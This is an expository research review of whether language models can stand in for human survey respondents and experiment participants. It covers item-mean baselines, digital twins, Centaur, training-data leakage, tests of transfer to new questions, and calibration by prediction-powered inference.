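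### Can a stand-in beat the item mean?

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as human surrogates. Among the papers that proposed such models, only six compared predictions with each participant's own answers across several questions, and none of the six included the obvious baseline of predicting the average answer to each question for everyone. Ahn and colleagues therefore ran the comparison with this baseline on four public datasets, using the average of the other participants' answers to predict each person's answer to a question.

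| Dataset | Stand-in | Stand-in's accuracy | Item-mean accuracy | Variation between people explained by stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues' 19 studies | GPT-4.1 with survey records | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini with survey records | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| US election survey, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments | SOCRATES, fine-tuned on 170 of them | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

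The item mean was more accurate on all four datasets. Accuracy is out of 100, but its definition varies between datasets, so only figures in the same row are comparable. On Twin-2K-500, the item mean reached 92.6% of the participants' retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins in the same reconstruction. The same twins can therefore have a high normalised accuracy and a weak correlation.

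The last column is the squared correlation between the human answers and the predictions after subtracting each item mean from both. Ahn and colleagues also matched each participant in the 19 studies with another participant's predictions, and repeated this 10,000 times. The result never exceeded 0.04%, compared with 4.4% for the correct matches, so the twins' predictions contained some information about particular people, but not much.

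How well a stand-in can predict people's departures from the average depends on how stable those departures are. Twin-2K-500 allows an estimate of this stability because its participants answered the same questions twice, typically about four weeks apart. For 49 of those questions, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean was stable and 38.8% was noise. If the noise is unrelated to the predictions, no predictor could explain more than 61.2% of the variance. The twins explained 5.3%, about a tenth of that maximum.

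The stable part has two components. The first, which Ahn and colleagues call the person signal, is a person's general tendency, such as rating most things a little lower than others do. The second, the person-by-item signal, is the part of a person's response to a particular question that this tendency doesn't predict. The woman from the interview, for example, might be relaxed about most taxes but firmly against one on fuel because she has a long commute. The person-by-item signal accounts for 54.8 of the 61.2 percentage points.

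The twins recovered about a tenth of the person-by-item signal. The person's own earlier answers to the same questions, which the twins never saw, recovered 58%, falling short of 100% because those answers contain noise too. The 58% shows that there were individual differences to predict, but it doesn't show that anyone knows how to predict them for new questions, where a researcher has more need of a twin.

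### Why more detail helps so little

In the 19 new studies, the share of variation explained rose from 0.1% with no information about the person to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with the full survey record. Other prompts and models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better. Although Centaur was trained on psychology experiments, it did worse than GPT-4.1 when Peng and colleagues used it to build twins.

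A description of a person can help with a question only if it contains something relevant to that question. The Twin-2K-500 results are consistent with this. On ten questions about people's own support for policies, the twins recovered roughly a quarter of the person-by-item signal, the part of the answers that was stable and particular to the person. On 29 questions outside that task, they recovered about 1%, although people's answers there were nearly as stable. A vote on a fuel tax is closer to the policy questions, where the twins did best but still missed about three-quarters of the signal.

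The models may also be making poor use of the survey records they are given. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a standard statistical method for predicting from many variables, to the same records. It explained 9.0% of the variation in the 19 studies and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the twins. The regression had an advantage, because it learned how the records relate to each question from other participants' answers, while the twins relied on general knowledge. Still, the result shows that the records contained useful information that the twins did not use.

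Fine-tuning one set of twins on human answers raised the spread of their predictions from 63% to 93% of the human spread in the 19 studies. But the person-by-item signal they recovered fell from 4.3 to 1.7 percentage points in those studies, and from 5.7 to 0.5 in Twin-2K-500. The fine-tuned models also became worse at predicting which questions get high answers on average. This resembles the clerical error with Ann, Bob and Carla, because the answers vary about as much as they should but mostly belong to the wrong people, which a researcher who checked only the spread would have missed.

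The item-mean baseline uses other people's answers to the same question, which arguably gives it an unfair advantage. People are most tempted to use a stand-in when nobody has answered the question yet, and then there is no item mean to use. A stand-in that makes a reasonable guess at the unknown average may well be useful in that case. But guessing the average doesn't show that a twin represents an individual, which is a stronger claim.

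### When personal detail does help

The revised version of Park and colleagues' study has better results, using a newer model and more information about each participant. Giving everyone the most common answer to each question matched 59.3% of the participants' General Social Survey answers. Claude Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% with only demographic information, 69.4% with the interviews, and 72.8% with the interviews and other survey answers. When the participants retook the survey, they matched 79.5% of their own earlier answers.

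When scores are divided by the retest figure, always giving the most common answer scores 75%. The demographic simulations are barely better at 76%, while the combined ones score 92%. The demographic simulations close about 5% of the gap between the most common answer and the participants' own consistency, the interview simulations about half, and the combined ones about two-thirds.

Park and colleagues also compared each simulation with a generic one that had no information about the person. The demographic simulations agreed with the generic one 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. The combined simulations agreed with the generic one 64% of the time and with the real person 73% of the time.

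This is evidence that the stand-ins can reflect how particular individuals answer, which the four datasets did not provide. The newer model can't fully explain the result, because with only demographic information it did barely better than always guessing the most common answer. It seems more important that the interviews and surveys covered many of the same topics as the questions. That would also explain why the interviews and surveys did not help with the economic games, which they did not cover.

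The personality results show that a score can mislead without a baseline. Demographic simulations correlated with participants' trait scores at 0.73, but their average error on a scale from 1 to 5 was 0.65, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The combined simulations cut the error to 0.47, compared with 0.30 when participants retook the test.

### Averages and effects

Pollsters and most experimenters don't need to know about individuals, so it may be enough for them if the stand-ins' average answer to each question is close to the human average. Peng and colleagues found that the twins' average answer differed from the human average by about 0.35 standard deviations per outcome. They calculated that a survey of ten randomly chosen people would have about the same error.

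Adding more twins would not help much, because their errors tend to be in the same direction. In two examples from Toubia and colleagues' study, the twins were less faithful to the participants because they gave better answers. One question offered a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu that kills 10% of those who catch it. About 45% of the participants refused it, compared with 4% of their twins. Another asked how many African countries are in the United Nations. The participants showed the anchoring effect, in which a high or low number mentioned beforehand pulls people's estimates towards it. The twins showed no sign of it, because 98.8% of them gave the correct figure, 54.

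An experiment measures the difference between two conditions, so some errors common to both cancel out. If a model overstates support for a fuel tax by ten points under each of two descriptions of the tax, it still gets the difference in support right. This may be one reason language models have often looked better at predicting experimental results than at predicting opinion.

Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) ran the most encouraging test, in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*. They collected 70 survey experiments with representative samples of Americans, had GPT-4 answer as participants in each condition would, and compared its answers across conditions. The simulated and real results correlated at 0.85 across 476 effects, and the simulations were at least as accurate as human forecasters. The published version, *Large Language Models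 Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants.

*LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) reports that the correlation was similarly high for unpublished studies that could not have been in the model's training data. But the correlation was low for field experiments, which take place outside the survey setting, and for differences in how demographic groups responded. A campaign could therefore get useful guidance on which message works best overall, but probably not on which works best on young women.

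The simulated effects were also too large, as in Park and colleagues' experiments. Correlation doesn't measure this. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is still perfect.

Cui and colleagues (2025) used language models to repeat 156 experiments in psychology and management. Hullman and colleagues report that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. Hoq and Weninger (2026) report in *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* that GPT-4 reproduced only 46% to 63% of interactions, where one factor changes the effect of another.

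The 81% figure means little without the 83% figure. Suppose a researcher simulates 200 experiments, 100 with a real effect and 100 without. At those rates, the simulation would report a significant effect in 81 of the first hundred and 83 of the second, so a significant result would be no evidence of a real effect. This is the worst case, because both figures are the highest among several models, and some of the human studies may have missed real effects. But a test that includes only experiments with known effects won't reveal this problem.

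How closely a stand-in matches people also depends on the model. Hoq and Weninger had three models repeat an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines, some with a credibility label from an AI system and some without. The labels accounted for about 0.3% of the variance in the human ratings, 0.2% in GPT-5.2's and 16.8% in a small Llama model's. All three models replicated the effect in the sense that the labels shifted their ratings significantly.

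### Narrow opinions and caricatured groups

Simulated people tend to be too alike. In Peng and colleagues' study, the twins' answers varied less than the participants' answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Ahn and colleagues found that the typical spread in three of their four datasets was between about half and two-thirds of the human spread. (In the 2016 election survey, it was nearly right.)

Trying to predict each person's answer accurately will produce some of this narrowing. Suppose 60% of rural drivers oppose the fuel tax, the rest support it, and a model is told only that a person is a rural driver. If it answers "against" for all of them, it is right 60% of the time but makes a divided group look unanimous. If it answers "against" for a random 60% and "in favor" for the rest, it reproduces the division of opinion but is right only 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

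Narrow spread also inflates effects, because researchers often divide an effect by the standard deviation. A five-point shift is 0.25 standard deviations if the standard deviation is 20 points, and 0.5 if it is 10. This probably explains a small part of the inflation in Park and colleagues' five experiments. On the General Social Survey, demographic simulations had 70% of the human spread. If the spread was similar in the experiments, it would inflate effects by a factor of about 1.4, but those simulations inflated them by a factor of 8.2.

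Rescaling the twins' answers to the correct spread would not restore the shape of the human distribution. Ahn and colleagues compressed the human answers to the same average and spread as the twins' answers, then compared skewness, a measure of how lopsided a set of answers is. Across questions, the skewness of the compressed human answers correlated at 0.75 with that of the original human answers. The correlation was only 0.40 for the twins' answers, so the model had done more than compress human opinion.

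The remaining differences between simulated people tend to follow group lines too closely. Among Park and colleagues' participants, the average correlation between ideology and an attitude was 0.26. In the demographic simulations it was 0.57, and adding interviews and survey answers lowered it only to 0.38. A party that tested its programme on simulated voters like these would underestimate how many of its supporters disagree with it on particular policies.

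Peng and colleagues' twins were more accurate for participants with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Park and colleagues found that richer material narrowed the accuracy gap between education groups from 6.9 to 2.7 percentage points, and between ideological groups from 7.9 to 5.2. The remaining 5.2-point gap equaled the difference in how consistently the ideological groups repeated their own answers.

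*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) combines 20 datasets from around the world into a single test of how well models simulate human behaviour. The best model scored 40.8 out of 100, and models had particular difficulty simulating specific demographic groups. Larger models did better, but giving a model more computation when it answers did not help. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into a helpful assistant, improved the simulations on questions where most people agree and made them worse where people disagree, which is where polls are most useful. This is roughly what one would expect from training a model to give one good answer.

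### Two rules for deciding when a match is good enough

Researchers can't tell from these scores when to accept a stand-in. Some use an indistinguishability test, modelled on Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell it from a human. In one version, human judges see texts by people and by the model and try to tell which is which. Hullman and colleagues describe another, in which a computer repeatedly draws one answer from the model and one from a person and checks which is more likely given how people in general answer.

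The second version has a serious flaw if a stand-in passes by winning these comparisons. In the earlier example, 60% of rural drivers oppose the fuel tax. A model that always answers "against" ties in the 60% of draws where the person also says "against". It wins the other 40%, where the person says "for", because its answer is the more common one. The model therefore never loses to a real person, even though it never gives the answer that 40% of the drivers would give.

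Human judges may be harder to satisfy, but a judge who reads one answer at a time can't notice that a thousand answers are too similar, or that each simulated conservative is conservative about everything. She also wouldn't notice if the answers were shuffled among people. Passing shows only that each answer could plausibly have come from somebody. That may be enough for characters in a training exercise, but a poll needs the right proportions of answers, and a twin has to answer as a particular person would.

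Nitay Calderon, Roi Reichart and Rotem Dror proposed the alternative annotator test in 2025 for the narrower purpose of deciding whether a language model may replace human raters who label material, for instance by marking online comments as abusive or not. The test needs at least three human raters and a modest set of items that they and the model have all labelled.

The test leaves out each rater in turn and compares how well the model and that rater agree with the remaining raters. Suppose Ann, Bob and the model mark a comment as abusive, but Carla doesn't. When the test leaves out Carla, the model agrees with both remaining raters and she agrees with neither, so the model wins. When it leaves out Ann, she and the model each agree with Bob and disagree with Carla, and this tie counts in favour of both.

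Suppose that over 100 comments, the model does at least as well as Carla on 85, and she does at least as well as the model on 90. Because the model costs less, the researcher sets an allowance in advance, say 0.15, or more if the humans are expensive experts. The model beats Carla if its rate of 0.85 exceeds 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75 by more than chance would explain. It passes the whole test if it beats at least half of the raters.

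A model that passes the test agrees with the group about as well as the group's own members do, so replacing one of them with the model is defensible for that task and that kind of material. Because the test measures agreement with the raters, a model that shares their mistakes will still pass. Passing also does not show that the model would label a comment as Carla would.

The test favours a stand-in that gives everyone the average answer. With the policy ratings of 80, 70 and 90, a stand-in that always answers 80 ties with Ann and is closer than Bob or Carla to the other two people's ratings. The same happens with the second policy. Favouring the average is reasonable when raters are all trying to apply one definition of abuse and their disagreements are mostly mistakes. But in an opinion survey, the researcher wants to measure the disagreement, and Carla's 90 isn't a mistake for the model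 to correct.

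## Does agreement on tested questions carry over to new ones?

If the digital twin of the woman from the interview matches 45 of her 50 answers about taxes and public services, a researcher might then use it to predict her vote on a road toll, which nobody has asked her about. The researcher would be assuming that because the twin matched her on the tested questions, it will also match her on untested ones.

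We can usually assume that a person who can answer one question can answer similar ones, but that assumption can fail badly with language models. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *Large Language Models*, cite a model that could reliably calculate (9/5)x + 32 but not (7/5)x + 31. A person who can do one of these sums can do the other. The model probably relied on having seen the first formula, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and must appear many times in its training text.

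Few researchers have checked whether stand-ins have the same weakness. Hullman and colleagues report that, of 53 studies in a recent review, only the one by Hewitt and colleagues compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with human forecasts of the same data.

### When the model has seen the test

Leakage is the presence of test material in a model's training data. Suppose researchers want to use a stand-in on 1,000 experimental scenarios, 100 of which were in its training data. It predicts people's responses correctly for 95% of those 100 and for 65% of the other 900, so its accuracy over all 1,000 is 68%. The researchers test it on 100 scenarios from well-known papers, 80 of which were in the training data. The stand-in scores 89% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 65), which is 21 points higher than its accuracy over all 1,000.

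Ludwig and colleagues trace this bias to the ratio between the probability that a scenario the researchers chose was in the training data and the probability for scenarios in general. In the example, the ratio is 80% to 10%, or 8. If it is 1, the researchers' choice carries no information about what the model has seen, and the test score is right on average. The score is also right on average if the model does no better on material it has seen. They call this condition "no training leakage" and show that without it, a test score doesn't measure how well the model would predict in the wider population.

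Companies often keep their training data secret, but outsiders can test what a model has memorized. Ludwig and colleagues took descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress, gave GPT-4o the first half of each description and asked it to complete the rest. It reproduced 344 exactly. The true overlap with its training data is probably larger, because a model can benefit from a text without being able to recite it. When told to ignore anything later than the bill's introduction, GPT-4o still completed 330 exactly. In another study they cite, Llama 2 predicted the risks companies faced from their earnings calls of September to November 2019, and it mentioned Covid-19 in over a quarter of cases.

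Ludwig and colleagues also had GPT-4o predict from the descriptions whether each bill passed the House of Representatives. It was right 91.2% of the time, which they attribute to leakage. The completed descriptions are better evidence of leakage, because only 7.4% of the bills passed, and predicting that every bill would fail would have been right 92.6% of the time.

Any model's training data is unlikely to include the woman's own answers, but it may well include the average answer to a well-known survey question or a paper reporting which version of a message worked best. Either could raise a stand-in's score without making it better at new questions.

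### New studies and random samples

One remedy is to use a model with published weights (the numbers that determine its answers) and to test it only on studies run after the weights were published. The results of those studies can't have been in the training data, and nobody can change the model between the test and its use. Closed models offer less assurance because their makers may keep training them. Ludwig and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4o's answers to identical prompts changed from month to month without an announced update.

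Testing on new studies works only for a limited time, because once the studies are public they can enter the next model's training data. New studies may also closely resemble old ones. A stand-in that predicts this year's survey on fuel taxes may be relying on last year's survey. That is fine for predicting next year's survey, but not for predicting answers on a subject that no survey has covered.

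The other remedy is to list every scenario of interest in advance and draw the test cases from the list at random. In the earlier example, a random sample of the 1,000 scenarios would contain about 10% that the model had seen, the same as the full list, and the expected score would be the correct 68%. Random sampling doesn't remove leakage, but it stops leakage from distorting the estimate. (If the researchers really cared about scenarios that nobody had published, the right figure would be 65%, and they should have left the published ones off the list.)

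In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2025) applied this to a simple game. Two players each ask for an amount from 11 to 20, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. Someone who doesn't think about the other player asks for 20. Someone who expects the other player to ask for 20 asks for 19, someone who expects 19 asks for 18, and so on. Manning and Horton wrote prompts telling GPT-4o to reason to different depths, then found the mixture of prompts that best matched the choices of fewer than 200 people in the original study.

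A close match in one game doesn't show that a prompt will work in another, because a researcher who tries enough prompts can nearly always find one that fits. If people sharing $20 with a stranger mostly give between $6 and $9, the instruction "offer between $6 and $9" fits them very well, but it can't be followed when there is only $5 to share. Setting aside half of the data for testing wouldn't reveal the problem, because both halves come from the $20 game. "You are self-interested but fair" might fit both games. Manning and Horton therefore tested their prompts on other versions of the 11–20 game. Prompts to pick particular numbers or act as historical figures sometimes matched people in one version but failed in others.

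They then varied the rules of the game, including the range of choices and the size of the bonus. Taking every combination gave them 883,320 games, some cooperative and some purely competitive. They drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one game each. In the average game, the model with their prompts gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as the same model without them. The model with the prompts also did better than two standard theories, by factors of 1.38 and 1.48.

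Since the draw was random, the estimates hold for the average over all 883,320 games, within a margin of error that Manning and Horton could calculate. They guarantee nothing about any single game, or about games that aren't on the list. They are also relative, and a model that raises the probability of the right choice from 10% to 15% has improved by a similar factor but is still a poor guide to what a person will do. (Both authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, a company that makes software for such simulations.)

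A researcher could do the same for fuel taxes. Twenty tax rates, ten uses for the revenue, six starting dates and five sets of exemptions make 6,000 possible proposals. If the twin matched the woman on 80 out of 100 proposals drawn at random, it would probably match her on between 71% and 87% of the 6,000. The researcher would still have no evidence about whether the twin would match her on the road toll, which isn't one of the 6,000 proposals.

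### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) present Centaur as a model that can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They built it by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of transcripts from 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Each transcript records one participant's whole session, including the instructions, what the participant saw, each choice, and any feedback.

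They scored Centaur by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to each participant's actual choice, averaged over choices, so lower is better. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and 0.58 to one of 56%. They compared Centaur with Llama without the fine-tuning, and with models that psychologists had designed for particular kinds of task.

| New element in the test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
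|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Number of options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Only scores in the same row are comparable, and the rows provide quite different evidence of transfer. For the top row, Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. It did better than the psychologists' models in all but one experiment. This shows that Centaur can predict the choices of new people, but only in experiments where it has already seen many others face the same decisions.

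The new cover story replaced spaceships looking for treasure with magic carpets but kept the underlying task the same. Changing the number of options altered the task itself. Players chose among three options, whereas Psych-101 had similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The psychologists' model gave the players' choices a typical probability of only 38%, compared with 33% for random guessing. Binz and colleagues had set that model's parameters on a two-option task, so Centaur's large lead is partly due to the psychologists' model transferring poorly to three options.

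Logical reasoning is the most demanding case, because Binz and colleagues had excluded all such studies from Psych-101. Fine-tuning still improved the predictions, but there was no model built by psychologists to compare them with. Centaur also did well on six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

All these data came from earlier studies, and Llama's original training text may have included papers about them. That wouldn't easily explain why Centaur beat Llama, since both learned from that text, but it may have helped Centaur against the psychologists' models.

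A later study, *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026), gives more reason for caution. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen models much smaller than Centaur on Psych-101. Size hardly mattered when the models were tested on new participants in familiar experiments. With suitable training, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Centaur, matched their reproduction of Centaur. The eight models they compared most closely scored between 0.509 and 0.537.

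They then tried the same eight models on 18 unfamiliar experiments from Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) introduced Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants. The scores ranged from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread nearly nine times as wide as on the familiar experiments. All fourteen models beat the study's best ordinary language model, which had no training on human choices, on familiar experiments, but only three did on unfamiliar ones.

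A researcher who looked only at familiar experiments would therefore see eight nearly equal models and have little idea which to trust on a new experiment. Larger models transferred better, so Centaur may do better than these. But Oh and Gobet conclude that such models are trustworthy only for the kinds of experiment they were trained on. They also note that no participant in either collection took part in more than one experiment. The data can't show whether a model that predicts someone's gambling will also predict how the same person sorts cards, which is the kind of transfer a digital twin needs.

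### Does the model use the question?

A stand-in can score well by using a pattern that has little to do with what the researcher wanted to study. If someone has pressed J in nine of the last ten rounds, J is a good guess for the next round whatever the task is. A new task may lack this pattern, or the pattern may lead to wrong predictions there.

In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) tested how much Centaur depends on such patterns by altering the text it received in four of the tasks on which it had done best. The transcript for one task includes instructions to learn which trees grow well in two gardens, pressing one key to plant a tree and J to reject it. The rest of the transcript describes each tree, the key pressed and the points won.

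Liu and Ding tried three changes. In the first, they removed the instructions but kept the record of each round. In the second, they replaced the instructions with a false instruction that the model must always output J wherever the text marks a choice, no matter what comes before or after. In the third, they removed everything except the sequence of keys.

Centaur still beat the psychologists' models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or false, and on two when only the keys were left. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. However, it did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using some of what they took out. They also say that their results don't invalidate the general approach, and that researchers should test such models on more unusual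 cases.

A good predictor of the participants' next choices wouldn't necessarily follow the false instruction, since the participants never received it and the record showed them pressing other keys. But a psychologist might want to use Centaur to predict how people would behave under new instructions. Participants who had really been told to press J every time would mostly have done so, and Centaur's predictions didn't change nearly enough to reflect that.

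Oh and Gobet ran a broader version of this test on 27 experiments, using eight of their smaller models rather than Centaur. They measured how much of each model's advantage over blind guessing remained after each change. Without the instructions, 84% remained on average. When they also masked the content of each round, so that a big black triangle became "a shape" and 50 points became "some points", the models did worse than guessing (−12%). With little more than the sequence of choices left, the figure fell to −26%.

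These results suggest that the models depend heavily on what participants saw and very little on the instructions. They also show that the choice of tasks matters. Xie and Zhu reported in 2025 that the history of choices was enough for Centaur to predict well. Oh and Gobet found the same on the two tasks of this kind that Xie and Zhu used, but not on average across all 27 tasks.

The negative figures mean that the model did worse than guessing. If it had merely lost information, it should have done about as well as guessing, so it must have made confident predictions that were wrong, perhaps because its training data had no text full of phrases like "some points". Part of the drop in performance may therefore be due to the unfamiliar wording. Liu and Ding acknowledge a similar problem in their own test, since the original text resembled Centaur's training data and the altered versions did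 not.

Shuffling the earlier rounds avoids some of this difficulty because it leaves every sentence unchanged. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out from three unrelated objects, so the order of the earlier rounds carried no information, and shuffling the rounds hardly changed the predictions of Oh and Gobet's models. In another, people chose between money now and money later, and shuffling did change the predictions, as it should, because each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

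A model can use the right information without thinking like a participant. Oh and Gobet don't claim that their models explain how people choose. In *Not Even Wrong*, Pirolli, Ritter and Stocco (2025) describe Centaur as a step towards a model of "behavior sans cognition".

### Predicting choices and making them

Most of Centaur's scores measure how well it predicts a participant's next choice when given everything the participant has done so far. A stand-in that replaces the participant has no such record and must continue from its own earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) call performance on the first task predictive and on the second generative, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other.

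They illustrate the difference with a game of two buttons. For 50 rounds, the left button pays out 80% of the time and the right button 20%. The odds then swap without warning for another 50 rounds. A player might press left until she has had a few losses, then change to right in round 56. A rule that predicts she will press the same button as last time is correct in 98 of the 99 rounds after the first, missing only her switch. But when the rule plays the game itself, it never switches. If it starts on the left, it will win about 50 rounds, compared with about 77 for the player.

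Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur in both ways on three tasks. In the two-button game, it predicted choices better than Llama did. But when each model played by itself, Centaur adapted only weakly to the change in odds, and in some runs it kept pressing the same button to the end. Llama's play was closer to the expected pattern, so anyone who picked a simulator by its predictive score would have picked the worse one. (The choices in this test came from a simple learning model rather than from people, so it doesn't directly measure fidelity to humans.)

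The other two tasks used human data. In the horizon task, players choose between two slot machines and have either one free choice or six. People with six choices are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a model built by psychologists, but it didn't show this difference when it played the task itself. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, players have to work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes from time to time. Centaur wasn't trained on this test. A model built by psychologists predicted and simulated people's choices better than Centaur, which made many more errors than people did, both by sticking to old rules and by abandoning correct ones.

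Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play the horizon task by itself and reached a different conclusion. Its average reward was 54.12, compared with 52.78 for people, a difference within the 3-point margin they had set for calling the two equivalent. They also found that Centaur explored deliberately about as much as people did. In another task, its simulated players showed the same range of learning strategies as real ones.

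These findings may be partly compatible. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often players chose the better machine from round to round, in both short and long games. Two groups can earn the same on average while playing differently. But that doesn't fully explain the disagreement about exploration. Settling it would require running both analyses on the same simulated games.

The distinction also matters for simulated users, the language models that developers use in place of customers when they test an AI assistant. Each message from the simulated user affects the assistant's reply, which affects the next message. If each message has an independent 95% chance of being one that a real customer might have sent, only about 60% of ten-message conversations will be realistic throughout. If simulated customers always have their booking numbers ready, developers won't see how the assistant deals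 with customers who don't. A simulator's high accuracy at predicting the next message in recorded conversations is therefore weak evidence that an assistant will do as well with real customers as it did with simulated ones. Developers would need to test the same assistant with both groups and compare how often customers achieve their goals.

### A test that would support transfer

A city council that wants to try out transport proposals on simulated residents could choose a model with published weights, keep a fixed copy, and list the topics on which it might want advice, such as parking, buses, fuel taxes and tolls. It should then choose whole topics at random to set aside for the test, and use only the others to adjust its prompts. A question about parking charges on one street is hardly new if the council has adjusted its prompts using questions about the next street, so setting aside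 individual questions would be easier but a weaker test. However, 200 test questions from eight topics are closer to a sample of eight than one of 200, so the margin of error will be wide.

The council also needs to ask real residents the test questions, after the model's release and before anyone has seen the simulated answers. Some questions should come in two versions. If residents' support for a fuel tax falls from 48% to 15% when the rate is ten times higher, but simulated support falls only from 48% to 45%, then the perfect match on the original question was luck. Changing the name of a street should not change either group's answers. Without residents' answers to both versions, the council couldn't tell whether people would have changed their answers as the stand-ins did.

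If the council plans to let simulated residents debate a proposal for an hour before voting, it has to compare them with real residents who have done the same. Accurate answers to separate questions wouldn't show how simulated residents respond to one another. If the council wants advice on a subject that isn't on its list, such as whether to close a school, it will have to ask some real people about it first.

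## How can a small human sample correct a stand-in's errors?

A council that can afford to ask only 100 residents about a fuel tax, but can simulate thousands, can use both samples. It can measure the simulation's errors against the human answers, then correct for them. This method, called calibration, differs from the tests described so far because it doesn't require the stand-in to be accurate.

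### Why accurate answers can give a wrong result

Twins that get most answers right can still need correction. Suppose the council wants to compare drivers with non-drivers and has twins of 500 of each. In reality, 40% of the drivers and 60% of the non-drivers support the tax, a gap of 20 points. The twins get 90% of the answers right in both groups, but their errors all follow the stereotype. Fifty drivers who support the tax have twins that oppose it, and fifty non-drivers who oppose it have twins that support it. Simulated support is therefore 30% among drivers and 70% among non-drivers. Overall simulated support is still correct at 50%, but the simulated gap is 40 points, twice the real one.

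The error in the gap between the two groups is the difference between the twins' average errors in each group. Here the twins average 10 points too low in one group and 10 points too high in the other, so the gap is off by 20 points. An accuracy score doesn't show whether the average errors are equal. They often won't be, since simulated people tend to give answers more typical of their group than real people do.

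Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation by Naoki Egami and colleagues (2024) that shows how serious this can be. When labels that were 90% accurate replaced human labels in a regression, the estimate had a bias of roughly 30%. Its 95% confidence intervals, which should contain the true value 95% of the time, contained it only about 40% of the time. Adding more simulated answers makes this worse, because the intervals shrink around the wrong value.

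*Do We Really Even Need Data?* (2025) traces all such failures to two causes. One is bias, as with the drivers. The other is that standard methods treat predictions as observations, so they ignore both the model's uncertainty and the natural variation among people. For instance, if a stand-in gives the same answer for every driver, the usual formula yields a margin of error of zero.

The problem extends beyond opinions to image labelling. Maranca, Chung and colleagues found in *Correcting the Measurement Errors of AI-Assisted Labeling in Image Analysis* that even the small errors of highly accurate labelling systems can substantially bias a study's results. Ludwig and colleagues point out that without any human answers for comparison, researchers can't assess the errors, and a seemingly harmless choice of model or prompt can change the result dramatically.

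### Correcting an average

The best-known method of calibration is prediction-powered inference. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) describes a version that adjusts to how good the predictions are.

The council asks n = 100 randomly chosen residents whether they support the tax and records 1 for yes and 0 for no. It simulates the same 100 people, and also N = 10,000 other randomly chosen residents whom it doesn't ask. Let H be the average human answer, P the average prediction for the 100 people who answered, and Q the average prediction for the 10,000 who didn't. The estimate of support in the whole city is

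H − λ(P − Q)

where λ (lambda) is a weight that sets how much the predictions count. If λ is 0, the council ignores them and reports the human average.

Suppose H is 0.52, P is 0.60 and Q is 0.63. With a full weight of 1, the estimate is 0.52 − (0.60 − 0.63) = 0.55.

We can read this result as a correction to either the simulation or the human sample. Support among the twins is 63%, but they overstated it by 8 points among the people the council could check, so the council subtracts 8 points and gets 55%. Support in the human sample is 52%, but the twins of those 100 people are 3 points less favourable than the twins of the other 10,000. This suggests that the sample happened to include slightly too many opponents, so the council adds 3 points and again gets 55%.

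The second way also shows why the twins' errors don't bias the estimate. Both groups are random samples from the same city, so P and Q are equal on average, however bad the twins are. The term in brackets is therefore zero on average. So for any fixed λ, the estimate is right on average, as the human sample alone would be, and good predictions make it more precise.

Bad predictions can reduce it. To find the best weight, let v be the variance of people's answers, w the variance of the predictions, and c the covariance between the two, which measures how far they rise and fall together. The estimate is the average of "answer minus λ times prediction" over n people, plus λ times an average prediction over N others. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by the number of items, so the variance of the estimate is

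(v − 2λc + λ²w)/n + λ²w/N

This is smallest when λ = (c/w) × N/(N + n). Putting that value back in, and writing r for the correlation between predictions and answers (r² = c²/vw), reduces the variance to

(v/n) × (1 − r²N/(N + n))

A human sample of n people without any simulation has variance v/n. The combined estimate is therefore as precise as one from a purely human sample of

n / (1 − r²N/(N + n))

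people. This number is the effective sample size.

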